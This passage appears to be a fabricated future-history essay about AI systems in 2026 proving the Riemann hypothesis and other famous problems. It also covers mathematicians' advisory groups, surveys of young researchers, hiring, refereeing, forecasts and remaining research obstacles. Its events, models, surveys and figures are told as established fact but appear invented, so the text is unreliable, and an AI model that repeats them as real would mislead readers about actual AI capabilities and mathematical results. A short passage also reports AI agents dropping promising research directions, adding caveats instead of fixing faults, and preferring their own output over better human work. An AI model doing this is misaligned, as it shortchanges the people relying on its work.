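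OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred to form an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Vakil, Melanie Matchett Wood and the physicist Edward Witten. Some mathematicians suspected that the group was a front for OpenAI. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, answers that the members receive no pay, that no one else takes part in their discussions, and that they have signed nothing limiting their public statements except the usual confidentiality terms.

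AGMAI asked mathematicians how companies should release results and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) sets out its recommendations, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes what the company did a week later:

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of October 6 |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | tests continue |
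| Name the model | "internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | ten summaries of the model's reasoning |
| Give the time and estimated cost for each result | computing estimates, in terms of ChatGPT Pro use |
| Report how many similar problems the model failed to solve, and how the company chose them | statistics on the number of problems attempted |
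| Use a repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub page, with alternatives under consideration |
| Pay for work to understand the results, with existing nonprofits distributing the money | a promise to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

OpenAI therefore met some of the requests fully and others partly. The statistics on attempts were the most useful concession, because nobody could have estimated the model's failure rate without them. Prompts also matter, because they can contain strong hints, as the one that reproduced Ryu's proof did. Readers who can't see the prompt can't tell how much help the model had.

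AGMAI also wanted papers with friendly introductions, ordinary terminology and proper citations. The Conversation's article describes an expert who found a favourite problem among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

OpenAI changed its approach again on October 26, when it released its results on local smoothing and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who advised on the release and organized groups to study the results. This is closer to what AGMAI wanted, although the experts still joined after a private model had done the work.

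Other mathematicians want no involvement with the companies. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) aims to protect mathematics "as a human endeavor". AHM's *Statements* (2026) calls the October 6 release "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. After the Riemann proof, AHM (2026) called for democratic oversight of AI companies. It also claimed that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct, a claim that is hard to defend after so many independent checks.

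### Students and postdocs

Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he warned them they might be entering a profession that "might not even exist". The audience was angry and asked questions during every slide. Scott Aaronson, who has a permanent post, wrote that he didn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

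The best evidence on how younger mathematicians feel comes from *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, a survey by three MIT doctoral students (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026). They collected anonymous answers from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics in the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% expected getting an academic post to be harder.

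The survey spread through email lists and group chats, so people with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer. The question about staying also recorded only the direction of change, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) overstates this result in its full headline, which says that AI has made 70% of graduate students think of quitting. On the other hand, nearly all the answers came in before the October release, and all of them before the Riemann proof.

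DeepTech reports that over half of the respondents who use AI in their research don't enjoy using it, and that about 17% of all respondents pay $200 a month for ChatGPT Pro. Among those with a subscription, 62% pay at least part of the cost themselves, and 23% have one through their department or university. One respondent feared that the job market would become a class struggle between those who can and can't afford the most powerful models.

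In their written answers, respondents described competition from AI. One research group had agreed to work on a problem without much help from AI. The group presented its unfinished work to a visiting student, who privately sent the group's leader an AI-generated proof. Another respondent had published a couple of papers that were essentially write-ups of proofs found by AI. The papers were good for their CV, the respondent wrote, "but I am not proud of them".

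Some answers were more hopeful. One person thought it equally plausible that AI would increase demand for mathematicians, because keeping up with it would take more people. Another, in applied mathematics, was comfortable betting that AI would not replace the ability to combine knowledge from different fields.

Students learn research by solving small problems, but these are the kind AI solves most easily. One respondent's first paper came from a tedious calculation passed on by an older student, and through that project the respondent also found a mentor for the rest of the PhD. The respondent wants supervisors to keep giving students such problems even when ChatGPT could solve them. Rivera, who teaches at Purdue University, similarly thinks students need to struggle with confusion and dead ends to develop the judgment to evaluate AI's output (*Statement on AI usage for PhD students*, 2026).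 Rivera also requires students to disclose how they use AI.

### Hiring and refereeing

Departments have usually judged candidates by the theorems they prove, but a theorem is weaker evidence of ability when a candidate might have obtained it with one prompt. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard to discuss the problem. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that departments give less weight to being first, particularly when AI could produce the argument with little effort, and give credit for clear explanations, good questions, formalization and software. It also recommends valuing independent proofs and partial progress that AI has since overtaken, which would help students whose thesis problems appeared in a company's release.

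One suggestion is that departments could, for now, let applicants submit research statements that don't mention future research. Presumably this is because nobody can say which plans will still be worth pursuing after the next model is released, and because an applicant who describes a good idea risks someone else giving it to an AI.

*Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes judging people through talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring instead of treating papers as decisive. These forms of assessment are harder to fake than a publication list, but they take much more time and may favour confident speakers and people whose supervisors can get them invited to speak. The Harvard group admits its own changes will also mean more work for faculty, at least temporarily.

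Referees are already short of time. Even before AI, a long technical paper could take years to review. Scientific American reported in June that journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, said AI could be extremely helpful but that its benefits were getting small compared with "the huge mess around it". In Brandenberger and colleagues' survey, strain on reviewing was one of the few concerns that AI optimists and pessimists shared.

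If each solution had two or three referees, as in First Proof, reviewing one manuscript for each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would require an estimated 744 to 1,116 reports. Lean can take over only the work of checking correctness.

### The case for enthusiasm

Many mathematicians find the same changes exciting. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI. Terence Tao looks forward to studying thousands of problems at once, instead of one at a time, and analyzing the results statistically. Daniel Litt wrote after First Proof's opening round that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer". Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to explore a much larger subject, correct errors in the existing literature and find new ways to explain it, while respecting colleagues who choose not to use AI.

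András Juhász of Oxford gives the most direct reply to those who want companies to stop. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits he fears for his job but argues that mathematicians shouldn't keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He wants to increase public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

This is a good argument against holding back results, but it isn't a reason for a university to pay someone to spend ten years becoming an expert. One survey respondent imagined an administrator choosing between paying $2,000 for a professor's AI use and $40,000 a year for a postdoc. Most of the people who would have to understand the new proofs in 20 years are still looking for permanent jobs, while Juhász, Tao and most of the other prominent enthusiasts already have them.

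## The obstacles researchers named, and which remain

Researchers listed the main obstacles years ago, so we can check how each one turned out. Szegedy gave an early list in a 2019 draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2020. The 2024 position paper *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* gives a longer list and divides each kind of task into levels of ability.

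### Obstacles largely overcome

Szegedy wanted a system to read ordinary mathematics, translate it into formal statements and learn from those it could prove. He saw several ways this could fail. The first translations might be too poor to learn from. The system might train on its own mistranslations and get worse, or get stuck trying to prove false statements. It might also master one field but be unable to move on to another. Szegedy also acknowledged that methods that had found short proofs might not work for proofs with hundreds or thousands of steps.

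The obstacles that came up most often in both papers are now largely gone:

| Obstacle | Earlier state | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce formal data | a 2024 count found 500 megabytes of proofs in six formal languages | the Riemann archive alone is about seven times the size of Mathlib |
| Long proofs | in 2019, most proofs found by machine were short | Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses 29,511 theorems |
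| Translation at scale | in 2022, Wu and colleagues judged 25.3% of translated competition problems perfect | Meta's ATLAS project formalized a large part of 26 textbooks |

The shortage of formal training data ended in an unexpected way. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), Kontorovich estimated that formal libraries held around 10 million training examples, while large language models typically needed trillions. He thought this shortage was the obstacle to progress, and that models trained only on ordinary language would not reason reliably at a professional level. AlphaProof followed the route that he and Szegedy recommended, training on autoformalized statements. But the model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was general-purpose and wrote its proof in prose. General models apparently needed much less formal data than either of them expected,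 and they then produced huge amounts of it.

The 2024 paper defines the highest level of theorem proving as solving problems beyond human ability, and it described this as "categorically out of reach" for the systems of the time. The unit distance result came 17 months later. AI reached the level below, running a whole formalization project without help, only after that, with Claude's Fermat proof in September 2026. The paper also predicted that AI would make its discoveries in formal systems, because checking them any other way would take too much work. This was right for the Riemann hypothesis but wrong for the unit distance conjecture, whose prose proof was short enough for experts to check.

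### Forecasts and what happened

Kontorovich imagined AI producing a million-line, incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people like him would spend the rest of their lives trying to understand. He called this a "nightmare scenario" but also "distant science fiction". The proof appeared three years later and was 17 million lines long.

Daniel Litt put money on a similar view. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that matched the best of 2025. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Besiroglu staked $250 against three times that amount. If *p* is the chance that AI succeeds, Litt could expect to profit only if

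750*p* < 250(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* is below 25%. In a statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), he wrote in February 2026 that he expected to lose, and he conceded in August. No AI paper had met the terms by then, but he thought one would very soon. October's 7/8 theorem was certainly good enough, though the terms also required AI to work alone and at a cost comparable to that of human experts, which is harder to judge from outside.

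Quanta Magazine reported Timothy Gowers's forecast in 2020, Willison (2025) quoted Litt's remark about the Riemann hypothesis, and Williams collected the two forecasts from 2026.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Szegedy | machines surpass people in general reasoning within a decade | undecided, but far ahead of most expectations in mathematics |
| by 2020 | Gowers | computers out-reason mathematicians by 2099 | undecided |
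| March 2025 | Litt | less than a 25% chance of top-level papers by AI alone by 2030 | conceded in August 2026 |
| July 2025 | Litt | an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is "obviously not" clearly on the horizon | proved 16 months later |
| 2026 | Terence Tao | an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 | 24 years too late |
| 2026 | experienced forecasters | 10% chance of another Millennium Prize solution that year | it happened |

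The last forecast may have been reasonable, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But recent forecasts have mostly underestimated progress. The professionals who predicted scores on the MATH benchmark in 2021 were also far too cautious. This is a reason to expect faster progress than experts predict, although Newell and Simon were too optimistic in the 1950s.

Szegedy's forecast has held up best so far. Silicon Reckoner's *What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?* objected that it is unclear which humans "human level" refers to. The objection is still fair, because current systems can prove theorems that no person could but are worse than many mathematicians at other parts of the job. Litt told Be Giant he had imagined that a model able to write one top-level paper could write any of them. Instead, he said, the models' best work covers a "fairly small sliver of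 what mathematicians do". The models still lack many human skills, but their extensive knowledge often makes up for it.

### Choosing questions and forming conjectures

Szegedy wrote in 2019 that there was no known way to steer a search towards interesting theorems. Searching for anything provable is a poor substitute, because a program can generate true statements forever. For example, stating the remainder when 17¹⁰⁰⁰ is divided by 1,009 gives a theorem that is probably new but of no interest.

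Early experiments with neural networks produced many conjectures of uncertain value. In 2020 a network built by Josef Urban's group proposed more than 50,000 formulas, but tens of thousands were duplicates. Urban said that the group could not yet prove the more interesting ones. Szegedy's group found that about 13% of its network's conjectures were both new and provable, but this doesn't show that any were valuable.

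*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* separates three kinds of conjecture. Lemmas that help to prove a chosen theorem are the easiest to judge, and current provers generate them routinely. Conjectures that are useful across a whole field are harder to judge. A system called Minimo starts from a field's axioms, proposes statements that should be difficult but provable, tries to prove them and trains on the results. This made it better at proving theorems it had not seen. But Minimo had worked with only a few dozen axioms, and its progress began to level off within five rounds.

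The third kind is an interesting conjecture in a new area. Machine learning has helped people find such conjectures by looking for patterns in data. Ju and Dong describe a project that rediscovered a known formula for the dimension of affine Deligne–Lusztig varieties, which are geometric objects used in number theory, and led to a new theorem. But such projects need a large, representative set of examples, and an expert has to turn the pattern into a precise statement.

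One possible test is to train a model only on mathematics published before a certain date, ask it for conjectures, and count how many of them later mathematicians proved or used. This would take a lot of work because the training data must exclude everything published after that date. The test would also favor models that propose fashionable conjectures. As Szegedy noted, a question that seemed important 100 years ago may look trivial today.

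Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects to treating this as a contest. He argues that most theorems have no direct practical use, so their importance comes from the value people give them, and that a machine can help mathematicians explore questions but can't decide what matters to them. This seems right, but a model could still learn to predict what mathematicians will value, as a good editor does. Claude's August result on the zeta function is an encouraging sign, because nobody had asked for it and experts cared about it.

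### Research judgment outside mathematics

Better evidence about judgment comes from other kinds of work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and grades the results by the standards it applies to people. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

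In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's overall index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

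*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar weaknesses in two longer projects. The agents proposed directions that impressed expert reviewers, but quickly gave them up because of results from poor or artificial data. When their own reviews found faults, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Both stopped before spending half of their budget for model use.

Some of this should matter less in mathematics. Lean returns an error message when a prover relies on a bad first attempt, while a bad research plan may look fine for months. Models can also be better at mathematics than at other work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1.

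Other weaknesses seem to carry over. Claude needed a person to tell it to keep going before it found its August result. First Proof's systems tended to skip the hardest steps, much as Epoch found that models miss what is important. Lean can't correct either fault. Models' preference for their own work is also a problem when they grade proofs or decide which of their results to publish.

### Building definitions and theories

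A good definition can make many proofs shorter. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* gives the example of filters. Most students never encounter them, but several proof assistants use them to define limits.

In a calculus course, *x* can approach a number from both sides, only from the left, or only from the right, or it can go to plus or minus infinity. The function's value can approach a number or go to plus or minus infinity. That makes 5 × 3 = 15 kinds of limit, each with its own definition. A theorem about applying one function after another would need 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 cases.

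A filter replaces these cases with a collection of sets that count as "close enough". For *x* going to infinity, the filter contains every set that includes all the numbers beyond some point. A function has a limit if, for every close-enough set of values, the inputs that give those values also form a close-enough set. This definition covers all 15 kinds of limit, and a single short proof is enough for all 45 cases.

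The 2024 paper puts inventing such definitions at the top level of autoformalization. Benchmarks that count theorems give little credit for it. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right, so most of the achievement was in finding them.

Researchers could measure part of this by asking a system to add definitions to a library and calculating

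lines saved = proofs before − proofs after − new definitions.

If a new definition and its basic lemmas take 200 lines but shorten 50 proofs by 10 lines each, the library gets 300 lines shorter. Some of those proofs should be ones the system didn't see when it chose the definition, because otherwise it could just name whatever text the 50 proofs had in common. Even with this check, a shorter library is not always easier to understand.

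In modest early attempts, LEGO-Prover stored lemmas for possible reuse, and other systems learned new tactics, though only in simple formal languages. AI systems now write thousands of definitions, but mostly to prove a particular theorem, as in the Fermat proof. This is probably because their task is to finish a proof, and developing a more general theory takes extra work with no immediate benefit.

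Szegedy and Kontorovich both worried that if a system succeeded in inventing its own concepts, it would produce "alien" mathematics that people could not follow.

### Writing proofs people can learn from

Topos Institute (2026), a set of slides connected with DARPA's expMath program, lists translating formal proofs back into ordinary mathematics as one of four challenges. Literal translation has long been easier in this direction than in the other. According to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, the model that correctly translated about 30% of competition statements into formal language in 2022 translated over 70% correctly in the opposite direction, on harder problems.

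But a literal translation explains very little. At 40 lines per page, even the shortest formal version of the Riemann proof would fill 1,900 pages. An author has to decide which steps are essential to the argument, which the reader can fill in, and which example to work through first. Kontorovich suggested in a footnote that another AI might digest an incomprehensible proof and explain it. Rubinstein's AI-assisted guide to the Riemann proof partly achieves this.

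First Proof's referees now grade exposition separately. Researchers could also test exposition by giving two groups of graduate students different accounts of the same proof, then asking them to prove a variation that neither account covers. If one group did much better, those students probably learned the method from their account and not just the result. This test would be slow and would need many students with similar backgrounds, but it would measure understanding more directly than a reader's impression that a text is clear.

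People also need a reason to write explanations. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem as a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping that a young mathematician would work it out in full. He later realized that claiming the result had removed the incentive to do so. A company that releases hundreds of barely readable proofs may have the same effect on many more theorems. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) describes how mathematical progress could stall even if AI became much better than people at mathematics. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks it is plausible if universities don't adapt. In *A beginning for mathematics*, he argues that people can deepen their understanding even as new results depend on it less.

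### Compressing and reusing huge formal proofs

The Riemann archive provides the best evidence on compression. Deleting unused code barely shortened it, but Anthropic's rewrite is over 200 times shorter than the original. Deleting unused code is therefore a very different task from finding a better proof, and AI can do at least some of the latter.

Length is a poor measure of quality, though, since the more readable of Anthropic's two rewrites is about four times as long as the other. It matters more whether people and AI systems can use the code to prove something else. Researchers could give the same prover two versions of a library, with the same budget, and compare how many new theorems it proves with each. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* suggests another useful test, in which a system has to handle the problems that maintainers faced in the recorded history of a real formalization project.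 These include repairing proofs after someone changes a definition, which matters a great deal in a library that people use for decades.

Avigad and colleagues single out the unit distance result and Claude's August result on the zeta function as AI work done well, partly because other mathematicians have built on both. Both came with written proofs that experts could follow. No huge formal proof has had comparable success yet, but the Riemann code is only two weeks old.

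### Stating advanced mathematics correctly

Checking that a formal statement matches the original is especially hard in advanced mathematics. As Szegedy pointed out, a paper may rely on definitions in a textbook, or use one word in slightly different senses in different places. A translator has to find these differences in meaning before writing the statement.

One proposal is to translate a theorem twice, independently, and have a prover check that the two versions are equivalent. But any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, so a faulty translation can pass the check. For example, adding the condition *c* < *a* to Fermat's Last Theorem makes it trivial, but now that there is a formal proof of the real theorem, a prover can easily show that each version implies the other.

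The check is informative only if the prover is weak. A prover that can unfold definitions and rearrange the logic, but not use deep theorems, can derive the faulty version from the correct one by ignoring the extra condition. It cannot derive the correct version from the faulty one, and this failure reveals the mistake. However, a prover that is too weak will also reject correct translations that look different, so someone has to choose which methods it may use. The check will also miss a mistake that appears in both translations.

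Researchers could test a method by taking correct statements, removing a condition from some of them, and counting how many changes the method catches and how many correct statements it rejects. The 2024 paper also sets higher goals. A system should notice when the original text leaves something out, and eventually correct an author's mistake by working out what the author meant. AI has made some progress on this. For example, agents in the Fermat project caught false statements. But a statement that is true and slightly too weak is harder to catch, because a failed proof won't expose the problem.

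### Predicting which problems AI will solve

It is still hard to predict what a particular system can do. In First Proof's opening round, an OpenAI model appeared to solve five of the ten problems and Google DeepMind's Aletheia six, with one of the six in dispute. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, each solved several that the other could not. How hard people found a problem also did not reliably predict whether the systems would solve it.

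Average success rates don't help much in predicting which problems a model will solve. OpenAI's model fully solved about 234 of the roughly 4,000 problems behind the October release, or about 5.85%. Someone who had given every problem that same chance would have been right on average but had no idea which ones to try.

The Brier score can measure whether a forecaster does better. It is the average of (*p* − *r*)², where *p* is the predicted chance of success and *r* is 1 if the model solves the problem and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Giving every problem the same 5.85% chance scores 0.055. If a forecaster could pick out 500 promising problems of which the model solves 30%, leaving 3,500 of which it solves 2.4%, the total solved would still be 234, but forecasts of 30% and 2.4% would improve the score to 0.047. They would also be much more useful, because trying only the promising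 problems would find 150 of the solutions with an eighth of the attempts.

The best clue so far to whether a system will solve a problem is whether a similar proof already exists, but a forecaster relying on it would probably have failed to predict the unit distance result. Researchers could test other clues by publishing a forecast for each problem before a system tries it. They would also need a full list of the system's failures as well as its successes.
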